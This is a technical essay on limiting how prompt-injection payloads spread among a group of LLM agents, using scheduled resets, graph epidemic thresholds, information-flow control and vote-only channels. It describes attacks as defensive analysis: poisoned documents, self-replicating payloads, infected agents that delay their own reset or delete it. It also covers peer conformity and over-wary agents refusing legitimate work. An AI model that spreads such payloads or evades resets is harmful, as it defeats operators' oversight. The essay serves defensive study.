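Renewal works even if nobody notices the theft, but removing the attacker is a separate step. Herzberg and colleagues assume that the operator reboots a server once someone detects the attack. Rebooting servers on a schedule too makes this assumption unnecessary.

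### Castro and Liskov's recovery procedure

A server under an attacker's control may behave perfectly until the attacker controls enough of the others. Castro and Liskov therefore recover every server periodically, without waiting for suspicious behaviour. Each server holds a full copy of the service's data, along with three trusted parts: a chip that signs messages without revealing its private key, a small read-only memory, and a timer whose rate an attacker can't change without physical access. Recovery has six steps:

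1. The timer goes off and hands control to a small monitor program in the read-only memory.
2. The monitor saves the server's data to disk and reboots the machine with correct code. It checks the code against a digest, a short fingerprint of the correct version, and can fetch a clean copy from the other servers.
3. The server announces new keys for the messages that others send to it, because an attacker may have copied the old ones.
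4. The server asks the others how many requests they have processed. It discards any entries in its log that are numbered too high, and until its data is correct it sends no messages above that limit.
5. The server sends the group a recovery request, which the group handles like any other request. Each server that executes it also changes its own keys.
6. The server compares its data with the others' and replaces the parts that differ.

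In the last step, the server only has to copy the pages of its data that are wrong. A tree of digests summarises the pages. In a group of 31, the server can trust a top-level digest that eleven others report, since at most ten can be faulty. It then follows any mismatches down the tree to find the wrong pages.

The server keeps its data through the reboot because it is probably healthy, and deleting a healthy server's data would create a fault. For the same reason, it continues to process requests while it recovers.

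### The window of vulnerability

Without recovery, the protocol's guarantee requires that at most f members fail in the system's whole lifetime. With recovery, it requires only that at most f fail within any window of vulnerability, whose length is

Tv = 2Tk + Tr.

Tr is the longest time between a member's failure and its recovery, and Tk is the longest time between key changes. The formula includes Tk twice because members may accept messages up to two key periods old. If it included Tk only once, a set of matching messages could include more than f from members that were faulty at different times.

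Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, measured recovery on four servers that ran a shared file system. With 205 MB of files, recovery took at most 43 seconds, 30 of them for the reboot. With 1 GB, it took 144 seconds, 107 of them to check and correct the data. Recovering the servers in turn gave windows of about 4 minutes with 205 MB and 10.5 minutes with 1 GB. They simulated the reboot with a 30-second pause and the trusted hardware with software, so timings might differ in a real installation.

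In a group of 31 with a four-minute window, every member could be faulty at some point within 15 minutes without breaking the guarantee, as long as no more than ten became faulty in any one window.

### An attacker who delays recovery

Sousa, Neves and colleagues (2006), in *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, argue that a system designed to tolerate at most f failures must finish its work before an attacker takes over f + 1 members. An asynchronous system has no limit on how slow messages, processors and clocks can be, so if the attacker can take over f + 1 members in some bounded time, the system cannot guarantee that it will finish first.

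Scheduled recovery doesn't avoid this problem if the schedule depends on the members' own clocks. A compromised member could slow its clock and postpone its recovery until more than f members have been compromised.

Castro and Liskov had already conceded that limiting the failures per window is "a synchrony assumption" (an assumption about timing) and argued that it is unavoidable. Their hardware timer addresses part of the objection by starting recovery on time whatever the server's software does. But recovery can still finish late, because the server needs replies from the others, and an attacker can delay those by flooding the network. Castro and Liskov give no upper limit on the window in that case, only an alert to an administrator when recovery takes too long. Sousa and colleagues instead propose a separate recovery subsystem with reliable timing.

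An ordinary program outside the agents should run the reset schedule. If the reset is an entry in a task file that the agent can edit, an infected agent can delete it. If the program waits for the agent to finish its current task, a payload can delay the reset indefinitely by prolonging the task.

### Extra members to cover for those in recovery

A member that is rebooting can't reply. If ten of the 31 are rebooting and ten faulty ones stay silent, only eleven remain, and the protocol needs 21 replies. It gives no wrong answers, but it stops. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, give the number of members needed to keep working with f faulty and k in recovery:

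n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1.

The group may get only n − f − k replies. Any two sets of that size must share more than f members, so that at least one shared member is honest. Two such sets share at least 2(n − f − k) − n members, and requiring this to be at least f + 1 gives the formula n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1.

With three of the 31 agents in recovery, the number of faulty agents the group can tolerate, f, falls from 10 to 8. The group can then count on 20 replies, and any two sets of 20 agents share at least nine. Keeping f at 10 with three in recovery would take 37 agents. With four of the 31 in recovery, f is 7, the same as in Garay's model of moving intruders.

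Sousa and colleagues also let members trigger an early recovery. If f + 1 members report that another is faulty, at least one of them is honest, so the system recovers the accused member immediately. If they only suspect a fault, the system waits for a free slot, so that no more than k healthy members are out at once. For 31 members with k = 3 and f = 8, reserving these slots lengthens a full rotation from 11 recovery periods to 44.

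They expect early recovery to work well against viruses and worms because these have "little or no intelligence to avoid being detected". That may not be true of a payload that a language model carries out, so early resets can supplement scheduled resets of agents but not replace them.

### What to replace in an agent

| | Server | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What starts the reset | Hardware timer | A program outside the agent's control |
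| Program | Operating system and service code, checked against a digest | Software, instruction files, skill packages, settings and scheduled tasks, from a signed copy |
| Keys | New session keys | New passwords and access tokens, with the old ones cancelled |
| Working memory | Cleared by the reboot | Context, deleted without a summary |
| Stored data | Compared with the other servers' data | Memory files, which have no correct copy elsewhere |

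If an administrator makes the signed copy from the files of an agent that seems to work well, the copy may contain a payload. Scripts the agent has changed and programs it has installed also need replacing. This is easiest if the agent runs in a container that the operator discards at each reset.

The last row is the hardest. The servers in Castro and Liskov's system start from the same state and must be deterministic, so the healthy ones hold identical data and comparing digests is enough to find an error. Agents have different conversations and write different notes, so a difference between their memory files doesn't necessarily indicate an error.

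The operator could safely delete all memory at each reset, but the agents would lose everything they had learned. The RTW-A defence in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* offers a compromise. A program checks each new memory's format, where it came from, what it applies to, how much authority it carries and when it expires. Notes about the current task get a "lease", so the agent can write them only for a limited time. A supplier's name and an audit date could pass these checks, but an instruction for future sessions would not. According to the paper, the defence has the drawback of making memory less expressive. The program also can't verify that an audit date in the right format is true.

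A group that votes needs less memory because a reset agent can rebuild what it needs from a read-only record of requests and votes, as long as software gives it only the necessary fields of each request.

### Returning to the same messages and documents

A newly reset agent may read the payload as soon as it opens the group's chat. Castro and Liskov faced a similar problem, because a recovered server might accept an old message that an attacker had sent while controlling another server. When their servers change keys, they therefore discard messages that aren't yet part of a complete set and reject new messages that use old keys. Similarly, reset agents could start without the old chat history or unread messages, keeping only votes in a fixed format.

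This rule blocks old messages but not new ones. An infected agent can send the payload again a second later, with valid keys.

Shared documents need a reset too. Software could withhold any document that an agent wrote since the last verified copy until an outside check clears it. RTW-A also lets ordinary programs read a suspect file and return a limited result, such as whether its format is valid, without showing the text to a model. Agents can then continue some of their work on the file without reading it.

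Even with clean files, a reset agent runs the same model, so the same payload can infect it again just as easily. Castro and Liskov say that recovery without added diversity helps against random software bugs, ageing and attacks that take longer than the window to succeed. Prompt injection often needs only one message, so a shorter window doesn't prevent it.

They suggest changing the software at each recovery to limit the time an attacker has to find a weakness in each version. An operator could similarly alternate between models or revise the agents' instructions. This would make attacks harder if each version needed its own payload, but one payload can work on several models, as AgentWorm's did. They also suggest restricting what a server can do after a recovery finds corrupt data. An operator could likewise stop any agent whose files had changed unexpectedly from sending free text.

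### How often to reset

The reset interval must be short enough that an infection can't exceed f before the next reset. Suppose one agent becomes infected just after a reset. If nobody cleans it and nearly all the other agents are clean, the number of infected agents multiplies by 1 + β each cycle, where β is the transmission rate. After t cycles there are (1 + β)^t, so the time to reach f is

t = ln f / ln(1 + β).

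| β | Cycles to reach 7 infected agents | Cycles to reach 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

A group of 31 agents can tolerate seven infected agents while four others are in recovery, or ten if none are in recovery. Tolerating three more infected agents gains less than one cycle, because an infection that multiplies soon uses up any extra tolerance.

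The formula gives an average, so an outbreak can pass the limit even if the operator resets the agents just before the average reaches it. Suppose each infected agent has a 50% chance of infecting one other per cycle, so β = 0.5. After four cycles there are five infected agents on average, but about 18% of outbreaks have more than seven. After three cycles, less than 1% do. An operator who wants at most seven infected agents should therefore reset every three cycles. At β = 3, there are four infected agents after one cycle and 16 after two, so the operator has to reset after every cycle.

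The infection also reaches seven agents sooner when it starts from more seeds. If three poisoned documents survive the reset and each infects an agent, this takes 2.1 cycles at β = 0.5 and 0.6 cycles at β = 3.

The length of a cycle depends on how often agents read each other's text. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* says that the speed of its worm's spread depends mainly on the interval between scheduled checks, and that with short intervals the worm could reach every connected agent within minutes, but it gives no measured times. If agents checked their messages every half hour, the 4.8 cycles would be about 2 hours 24 minutes and the 1.4 cycles about 42 minutes. Zhang and colleagues' projection used rates between 2.0 and 4.2, which would leave 1.8 to 1.2 cycles.

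### All at once or in turns

These calculations assume the operator resets all the agents at once. If the files, messages and documents are also clean, no copy of the payload remains and the infection ends. The group can't work during the reset, and every agent loses its context, so no task can depend on more than a few cycles of unsaved work. The operator could shorten the interruption by starting a second group from the signed copy and switching to it, but the new agents mustn't read the old ones' free text.

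Resetting agents in turns keeps the group running, but agents that are still infected can reinfect those that are already clean. Suppose the operator divides the agents into g equal groups and resets one group at the end of each cycle. An agent that becomes infected at a random point in the rotation can spread the payload for between 0 and g − 1 further cycles before its reset, or (g − 1)/2 on average. The reproduction number is therefore

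R = β(g − 1)/2.

The table applies this to the 31 agents at β = 0.5, ignoring small differences in group size. The last column uses the formula n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1.

| Agents reset together (k) | Cycles for a full rotation (g) | R | Infected agents the group can tolerate (f) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.75 | 7 |
| 7 | 5 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

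Resetting four agents per cycle leaves about 19 of the 31 infected in the long run. Resetting eight brings R below 1, to 0.75, so an outbreak dies out after infecting four agents on average, but the group can then tolerate only four. With eleven resets per cycle, the average outbreak infects two agents and the group tolerates two. At this transmission rate, faster rotation reduces both the number of infections and the number the group can tolerate, so many outbreaks would still exceed the limit.

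Resetting agents in turns works much better against a slow payload. At β = 0.1, resetting three agents per cycle gives R = 0.5, so an outbreak infects two agents on average, and the group tolerates eight infected agents. At β = 3, even a three-cycle rotation gives R = 3, and the operator would have to reset every agent at once or first reduce the transmission rate.

Castro and Liskov could safely recover servers in turns because a compromised server didn't automatically compromise the servers it sent messages to. Their limit on failures per window already accounts for how quickly an attacker can compromise servers.

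### Tests on agents

In the closest tests of resets on language-model agents, by Zhang and colleagues, AgentWorm's payload survived restarts but not the discarding of the whole container. This result supports replacing an agent's files as well as its context. Neither these trials nor the tests of RTW-A varied the time between resets or compared resetting all agents at once with resetting them in turns. The intervals above therefore rest on the growth formula and on transmission rates from laboratory attacks. A useful experiment would infect one agent in a group that shares documents, reset the agents at several intervals, and count how many were infected at once.

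## Who can reach whom: communication graphs and information-flow limits

Frequent resets limit how long an agent stays infected. An operator can also limit how many others the agent can infect in that time. A communication graph shows which agents can pass text to which others, whether by message, file or shared service. The calculations so far let every agent write to every other, but many groups have a sparser graph.

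### The largest eigenvalue

Let b be the transmission rate through one link, from an infected agent to one particular clean agent that reads its messages. If all 31 agents are linked, each has 30 links, so β = 30b and the infection dies out when 30b is below the clearance rate γ. On any other graph, the condition for the infection to die out quickly is

b/γ < 1/λ.

Here λ (lambda) is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for each agent that has a 1 where one agent can write to the other and a 0 elsewhere. It is the factor by which the number of routes grows with each extra step. If all 31 agents are linked, a message can go to any of 30 agents at every step, so λ is 30. On a ring, it can go to two, so λ is 2. In a star, 30 agents communicate only with a central one, so a message can go from the centre to any of 30 agents, but from each of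 them only back to the centre. The number of routes grows 30-fold every two steps, so λ is the square root of 30, about 5.5.

| Layout of the 31 agents | λ | Infection dies out quickly if b/γ is below | Agents one infection can eventually reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All linked | 30 | 0.033 | All the others |
| Star | 5.5 | 0.18 | All the others |
| Ring | 2 | 0.5 | All the others |
| One-way chain | 0 | (no limit) | Everyone further down the chain |

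*Epidemic Spreading in Real Networks* (2003) gave this threshold for arbitrary graphs, with a proof that relied on some approximations. Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley (2005), in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, proved it without them for two-way links. They measured time in units of 1/γ, the average time an agent stays infected, and showed that the infection lasts on average at most

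(1 + ln n) / (1 − λb/γ).

For 31 agents, this is about nine units when λb/γ = 0.5 and about 44 when λb/γ = 0.9, even if all 31 are infected at the start. The same eigenvalue determines the threshold in many other infection models, including ones with temporary immunity, according to *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010).

An infection above the threshold may still die out quickly. Ganesh and colleagues prove that this happens on a large star even at several times the threshold. An infection on a ring also spreads less than one would expect from λ if cleaned agents become immune. It can then only move left or right from where it started, and it eventually stops in both directions (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, 2008, *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*).

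An operator can stay below the threshold without calculating λ. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that λ is never larger than the highest number of links any one agent has. If no agent has more than four links, the infection dies out quickly whenever b/γ is below 0.25.

### One-way chains

In a one-way chain, each agent writes only to the next, as in a pipeline where one agent extracts data, another checks it and a third writes the report. A payload can't return to an agent that the operator has cleaned, so λ is 0 and the infection dies out at any transmission rate. But every agent further down the chain can catch it once.

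Suppose agent 7 in a chain of 31 opens the poisoned PDF, and each agent that reads the payload has a 90% chance of adopting it and passing it on. On average, the payload infects about eight of the 24 agents after agent 7. In 35% of cases it infects ten or more of them, which takes the total, counting agent 7, above the limit of ten. A coordinator that writes to 30 workers and never reads their replies also gives λ = 0, and it can expose all 30 in one step.

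The operator therefore also needs to count how many agents an infection could reach from each possible entry point. If the 31 agents worked in three separate groups of ten, with one agent on its own, a single poisoned document could infect at most ten. In the team of six programming agents, a layout that let the infected agent reach only one teammate stopped most of the spread.

### Experiments with different layouts

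In *NetSafe*, an early study of how a group's layout affects attacks on it, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that highly connected groups were more vulnerable and that task performance in a star layout fell by 29.7%. *Topology Matters* (2025), which studies how layout affects leaks of private data, describes earlier work in which fully connected groups were particularly vulnerable.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, told some members of a group to spread misinformation, then had the group discuss questions for three rounds. On common-sense questions, they measured the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers, with and without a defence that cuts suspicious agents' links:

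| Layout | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, with defence | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3, with defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 46% | 28% | 55% | 31% |
| Tree | 45% | 32% | 63% | 29% |
| Star | 49% | 29% | 74% | 29% |
| Random graph | 54% | 29% | 76% | 32% |

Between 24% and 29% of the agents already gave such answers before any discussion. With both models, discussion did more damage in the star and the random graph than in the chain. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, the random graph did better than the chain (41% against 50%).

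A more recent experiment found nearly the opposite pattern. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) gave five agents the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a person with a given profile earns more than $50,000. They replaced some agents' answers with a sexist answer and justification, then counted how often the other decisions changed compared with a run without the replacement. The experiment used Qwen and Gemma models.

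Chains and rings were the most affected, and fully connected groups were among the least affected. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the first agent's answer in the chain changed about 25% of the next agent's decisions. In the fully connected group, replacing fewer than four of the five answers changed few decisions, and replacing four changed only about 12%. In the star, replacing the central agent's answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions, but replacing up to three outer agents' answers hardly affected the central agent.

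The two results are compatible because a wrong answer and a payload spread differently. In a fully connected group of five, an agent reads one wrong answer alongside three right ones and can side with the majority. In a chain, it reads only the wrong one. A payload doesn't need a majority, since an agent that reads 29 clean messages and one payload becomes infected if it obeys the payload. Extra links therefore help against a mistaken agent but add risk when one agent carries a payload. (Clean messages might still distract the reader, as they seemed to on the private copy of Moltbook.)

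Chataigner and colleagues also found that the bias could have more effect when another agent relayed it. In the ring, the last agent passes its answer back to the first, which then makes the final decision. Replacing the last agent's answer changed 14% of final decisions, but replacing the answer of the agent before it changed 28%. They suggest that the first agent recognised the bias when it was stated bluntly but missed it when it was paraphrased.

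The model can matter more than the layout. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tested groups of agents on harmful browser tasks. For Qwen3-VL, the star was the riskiest layout, with a harmful-task rate of 37%, compared with 20% to 21% for the chain and mesh. For Llama 70B, the mesh was the worst, at 36%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 3% or less in every layout.

In a very small group, perhaps no layout offers much protection. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted one instruction in groups of four agents built with popular frameworks, and in chains and stars the error took over the group 89% to 100% of the time. Layout should matter more in larger groups. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) estimated R for unsupported claims at 0.86 on a ring and 1.21 on a graph where a few agents have very many links, which fits the eigenvalue rule.

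### Cutting links during a run

An operator can start with a dense graph and remove links once an agent looks suspicious. G-Safeguard does this after every round. It converts the agents' messages into lists of numbers and gives these and the communication graph to a small neural network, which estimates how likely each agent is to be compromised. It then deletes the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so other agents don't read their messages in the next round.

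Wang and colleagues trained the network on groups of eight agents and applied it unchanged to groups of 20 to 80. With 65 agents, it reduced the share of compromised agents after three rounds from 51%, above the one-third limit, to 12%, well within it. With 80 agents, the share fell from 23% to 2%. The network sometimes failed against attacks through tools. In the chain with Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, the share rose from 21% to 29%.

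Wang and colleagues concede that some agents are already compromised by the time the defence identifies an attacker. This delay could be harmful when the attack is a payload. If all 31 agents are linked and one message infects 15 others, the number of infected agents exceeds the limit of ten before the first check. The attackers also spread false answers, which tend to disagree with the other agents' answers. OpenAI's self-replicating email contained no false answer, so it might not stand out in this way.

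### Making agents less trusting

If the links have to stay, the operator can try to lower b by making agents less willing to follow each other's instructions. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné-Lefebvre et al., 2025) simulated a group of agents working towards a shared goal, compromised one of them, and found that malicious instructions spread over several hops. It tested two general safety instructions and two "vaccines", which are false memories of having handled malicious input safely.

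These defences reduced both the spread of malicious instructions and the number that agents carried out, but they also tended to make the agents worse at cooperating, which is the "tax" in the title. Ordinary requests from colleagues also arrive as instructions in other agents' messages, so an agent that has become wary of such instructions may refuse legitimate work.

A narrower warning might reduce cooperation less. The warning that stopped the action payloads in the chain experiment told agents to refuse any request that also asked them to pass it on, and colleagues seldom need to make such requests. Nobody appears to have compared how much the two kinds of warning reduce cooperation.

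### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Information-flow control doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Ordinary software labels each piece of data by where it came from and enforces rules about where it may go. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, built an agent called CaMeL on this principle, with two language models:

- The planner reads only the user's request, and writes a short program to carry it out.
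- The reader extracts the values that the program needs from emails, web pages and documents. It has no tools, and the planner never sees the text it reads.

An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks each tool call against rules. For example, a rule could block a file transfer to an address that came from a stranger's email.

In the group of 31, agent 7's planner might write a program that gets the price and audit date from the supplier's PDF, compares them with the owner's limits, and votes. The component that reads the PDF is exposed to the hidden line, but it can only return a price and a date, so it can't add a step that quotes the note to the other agents.

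CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injection attacks, while guaranteeing that its rules held. The same system without protection completed 84% and used just over a third as many tokens. CaMeL has particular trouble with tasks where the plan depends on what a document contains, such as a request to do whatever an email asks.

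*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) describes a more flexible system called FIDES. Its planner decides on one step at a time and can read untrusted text if it has to. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trustworthy and another for who may see it. Once the planner reads untrusted text, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the software blocks actions that require a trusted context. FIDES normally keeps untrusted text out of the context by storing tool results in variables and showing the planner only their names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool or have a separate model answer a restricted question about it, such as a yes-or-no question. Costa and colleagues report that hiding text this way lets the agent complete a wider range of tasks securely.

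Either system can limit how many agents a payload infects, even without an estimate of b. Suppose 23 of the 31 agents never show their planners text from other agents or documents, and the other eight read free text. A payload might spread among those eight indefinitely, but it can't infect the 23. The protected agents may still carry the payload as data, and one of them could forward a poisoned document that infects one of the eight.

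This limit covers infected agents but not wrong votes by uninfected ones. If all 31 agents use the same PDF with a false audit date, all 31 votes may be wrong although no agent is infected. CaMeL isn't designed to prevent attacks that only change what a text says. The limit also fails if the software leaves a route between agents unlabelled, such as memory files. Free discussion is difficult for the same reason as with the RTW-A defence.

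### How many links agreement needs

Removing links to contain a payload can also make agreement impossible. Dowden notes that, with a fixed set of f faulty members, agreement in a group that satisfies n > 3f also requires at least 2f + 1 routes, with no intermediate member in common, between every two members. A receiver can then trust the version of a message that arrives by most routes. A star or a ring has too few routes to tolerate even one Byzantine member.

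Moving faults need still more routes. Dowden proves that agreement can fail if removing 4m or fewer members would separate some member from the source of a message, where m is the number of intruders. With one intruder, suppose that W, X, Y and Z are the only members between the source and a distant member P:

- In one run, the source's value is 0. The intruder alternates between W and X, and both always report 1 because the one it has just left relays a value it planted.
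- In another run, the source's value is 1. The intruder alternates between Y and Z, and both always report 0.

P receives the same reports in both runs, 1 from W and X and 0 from Y and Z, so it can't tell which value is true. With five intermediaries, one intruder can corrupt at most two of the reports when a message takes two rounds to arrive, so the majority is right.

If every agent must be able to report its vote, the group therefore needs a connectivity of at least 4m + 1, meaning that removing fewer than 4m + 1 agents cannot split it. Each agent then needs at least 4m + 1 links, and λ is never below the smallest number of links any agent has. The table applies Dowden's results to 31 agents. Its last two columns describe the sparsest network for which his theorem guarantees a protocol.

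| Moving intruders | Connectivity needed | Connectivity known to be enough | Rounds the protocol takes | b/γ must be below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 372 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 186 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 21 | 25 | 124 | 0.04 |

When all 31 agents are linked, the protocol takes 62 rounds, and containing the payload requires b/γ below 0.033. If the group must tolerate five intruders, it can remove too few links to improve containment much. If it must tolerate only one, it can remove more than two thirds of the links, which raises the limit on b/γ about threefold. But the protocol then takes six times as many rounds, because messages travel through intermediaries and members repeat them, and this gives the payload more time to spread.

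### Accuracy also needs links

Links also help agents correct ordinary mistakes. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, ask when a graph can have enough links to make agents accurate but few enough to contain the spread of faults. In their model, each agent adopts the majority answer among its own and its neighbours'. If each answer is right 65% of the time, independently of the others, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

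They combine this with a condition for containing false claims in a group of 32 agents. While an agent is spreading a claim, it exposes each neighbour 0.12 times on average, and an exposed neighbour adopts the claim with probability q. An agent with k neighbours therefore passes the claim to an average of R = 0.12qk of them.

| Chance of adopting a claim (q) | Neighbours that keep R below 1 | Neighbours that also give 90% accuracy |
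| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/6 | Any number | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | Up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | Up to 12 | None |

In the last row, no graph satisfies both conditions. The real situation may be worse, because 31 copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Extra neighbours then improve accuracy less than the formula predicts, but each one still adds a link that a payload can spread through.

The result assumes that an agent exposes each neighbour just as strongly when it has more of them. Niu and colleagues prove that R doesn't depend on the number of links if each agent instead divides a fixed number of messages among its neighbours. Posting to a shared channel fits the first assumption because every reader gets the full payload, while sending only one private message per round fits the second. Capping messages per agent could therefore contain a payload without removing any links, although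 each vote would take longer.

They also ran an experiment with six Grok 4.3 agents, one of which spread a false claim. It convinced an average of 0.67 neighbours when each agent had two, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. The chance per neighbour was always one third, because the researchers labelled each source with a reliability score and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The results confirm that the number of neighbours convinced grows in proportion to the number of links, but they provide little evidence of how easily agents believe false claims without such labels.

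### Separate channels for votes and free text

Agreement and majority voting need many links, but those links only have to carry answers, so a designer can use one graph for votes and another for free text. Ordinary software delivers every agent's vote to all the others and rejects anything except "approve" or "refuse", while each agent can send free text to only a few others. The vote graph then has the connectivity that Dowden's theorem requires, and λ for the payload depends only on the sparse text graph.

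Rozan and colleagues show how to calculate the risk when an infection can travel through two networks at once. If members have similar numbers of contacts within each network, the combined R is roughly the sum of the two networks' separate R values. A network that carries only votes adds nothing to the combined R.

Adding one free-text channel can undo the protection of a sparse communication graph. Suppose b/γ is 0.05 and agents exchange free text around a ring. Rozan's formula counts one neighbour that each agent can still infect, besides the one that infected it, so the ring contributes 0.05 to R. If the designer adds a comment box to the ballot so that agents can explain their votes, each agent can also infect 29 others through the comments. That adds 1.45, which raises the combined R to 1.5.

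The agreement protocol should also run in ordinary software, with each agent supplying only its vote. Otherwise, a model could relay other agents' votes wrongly or add text to them.

Separate channels don't stop an infection from spreading if all 31 agents open the supplier's PDF or read the same folder or memory store. Agents also sometimes find routes that nobody intended, including between supposedly isolated containers. The communication graph therefore has to include every document and service.

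Some groups also need to discuss reasons. An agent that has found a flaw in the supplier's contract may be unable to express it in a fixed format, and on a sparse text graph the explanation reaches other voters late or not at all. If the designer opens a wider channel for explanations, a payload can spread through it too.

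## Errors that spread without an attacker

A ballot that accepts only "approve" or "refuse" keeps payloads out, but mistakes can still spread. Suppose nobody has planted anything in the supplier's PDF. Agent 7 misreads the contract, concludes that the supplier has passed an audit, and tells the group. Some of the other agents would have read the contract correctly on their own, but they accept the claim and vote to approve. This is error contagion, in which an agent adopts another's mistake or unsafe plan because a peer presented it, without any hostile payload.

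Several agents can also make the same mistake independently. If all 31 run the same model and one clause of the contract is confusing, twenty of them may misread it without exchanging a message. The votes look the same whether an error spread between agents or came from a shared weakness, but cutting links between agents prevents only the spread. Researchers distinguish the two by asking a model a question before it has seen its peers' answers and again afterward.

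### Yielding to a wrong majority

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch reported that people often gave up a correct judgement when everyone else in a group contradicted it. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted his method to eleven language models, using 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. In their test, BenchForm, six scripted peers all give the same answer, and then the model answers. In some versions the group has already discussed earlier questions. The table gives averages for the largest model in each of five families.

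| Peers' answers to earlier questions | Peers' answer to this question | Share of its own right answers the model abandoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (no earlier questions) | Wrong | 23.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 31.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 47.2% |

In the last row, the peers gave the same correct answer that the models had given alone. Weng and colleagues count the models' change of answer as conformity, but it looks more like misplaced distrust. After seeing the peers fail, the models rejected a correct answer because of who gave it. An agent that has made mistakes in front of the group may therefore struggle to correct the others later.

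In the first row, the rate ranged from 10% for the largest Llama 3.1 model to 40% for Gemma 2. Smaller models could be far worse. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 abandoned 95% of its right answers, compared with 29% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

Weng and colleagues also asked two models why they had gone along with the group. Llama 3's answers acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2's did so in only 7 of 260. Operators therefore can't rely on an agent's own account to learn whether it reached its view independently.

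These models are now old, but newer ones still adopt their peers' wrong answers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran a similar test on 23 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026. The questions were broad-knowledge multiple choice (MMLU), hard science multiple choice (GPQA), and short factual questions without answer options (SimpleQA). The table gives the share of a model's right answers that it replaced with the peers' wrong answer.

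| What the peers assert | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One peer gives a wrong answer | 11% | 37% | 43% |
| A wrong majority, with one correct dissenter | 15% | 46% | 55% |
| Four peers give the same wrong answer | 23% | 55% | 71% |

When models abandoned an answer after four peers gave a wrong one, they switched to the peers' answer 84% to 89% of the time. If the extra text had merely made the models' answers less stable, the new answers would have been more scattered. Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, which are easier to overturn. But when Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that a model had already kept against one wrong peer, four wrong peers still reversed 15% of them on MMLU and 34% on GPQA.

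Suppose agent 7 posts a wrong answer, and each of the other thirty agents reads only that post before answering. If all thirty would have answered correctly on their own, the first row implies that agent 7 misleads about three of them on an MMLU question and about thirteen on a SimpleQA question.

The averages cover a wide range, from 2% to 84% across models on MMLU. Models that answered more questions correctly alone yielded less, while size made no difference in this pool. But the pool contained no model above 70 billion parameters and no leading commercial models, and scripted peers can't reply or change their answers.

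How peers presented their answers mattered less than one might expect. Peers who claimed to be certain persuaded models less often than peers who just stated the answer, and giving a one-line reason made peers slightly more persuasive. Similarity between agents may matter more. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agents adopted wrong answers more often from peers presented as similar to themselves, which suggests that errors could spread more easily in a group of 31 identical agents.

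One dissenter does not always protect the other agents from yielding to their peers. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, a correct dissenter reduced yielding, but a dissenter with a different wrong answer gave no reliable protection. Even a correct dissenter can increase yielding. In BenchForm, one dissenter increased Qwen2's yielding to peers it had learned to trust from about 30% to 40%, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* mentions another study in which a single correct ally made most models conform more.

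### Debate that lowers accuracy

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) replaced the script with a real debate between three agents. Each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and revises its own answer twice. The majority answer at the end is the group's answer. The study compared it with the majority of the first answers, which the agents gave before reading each other's.

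Ten groups of agents, with different mixtures of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, debated three sets of questions. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons. Accuracy fell for all ten groups on common-sense questions and for seven on MMLU, but rose for six on school mathematics. The largest loss was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. Many of the other changes were no bigger than the standard error, about two percentage points, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single comparison. All three models are also weak by current standards.

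Agents that changed their answers moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

A team's structure affects how far a mistake travels. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, made some members faulty, either by rewriting their instructions or by inserting errors into their messages. Accuracy dropped by 5.5% in teams with one agent above the others, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in teams that worked in a chain. The paper attributes this to the top agent seeing several versions of the same answer, so it can notice one that differs. In a later experiment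 with biased answers, Chataigner and colleagues also found that chains were among the most vulnerable layouts.

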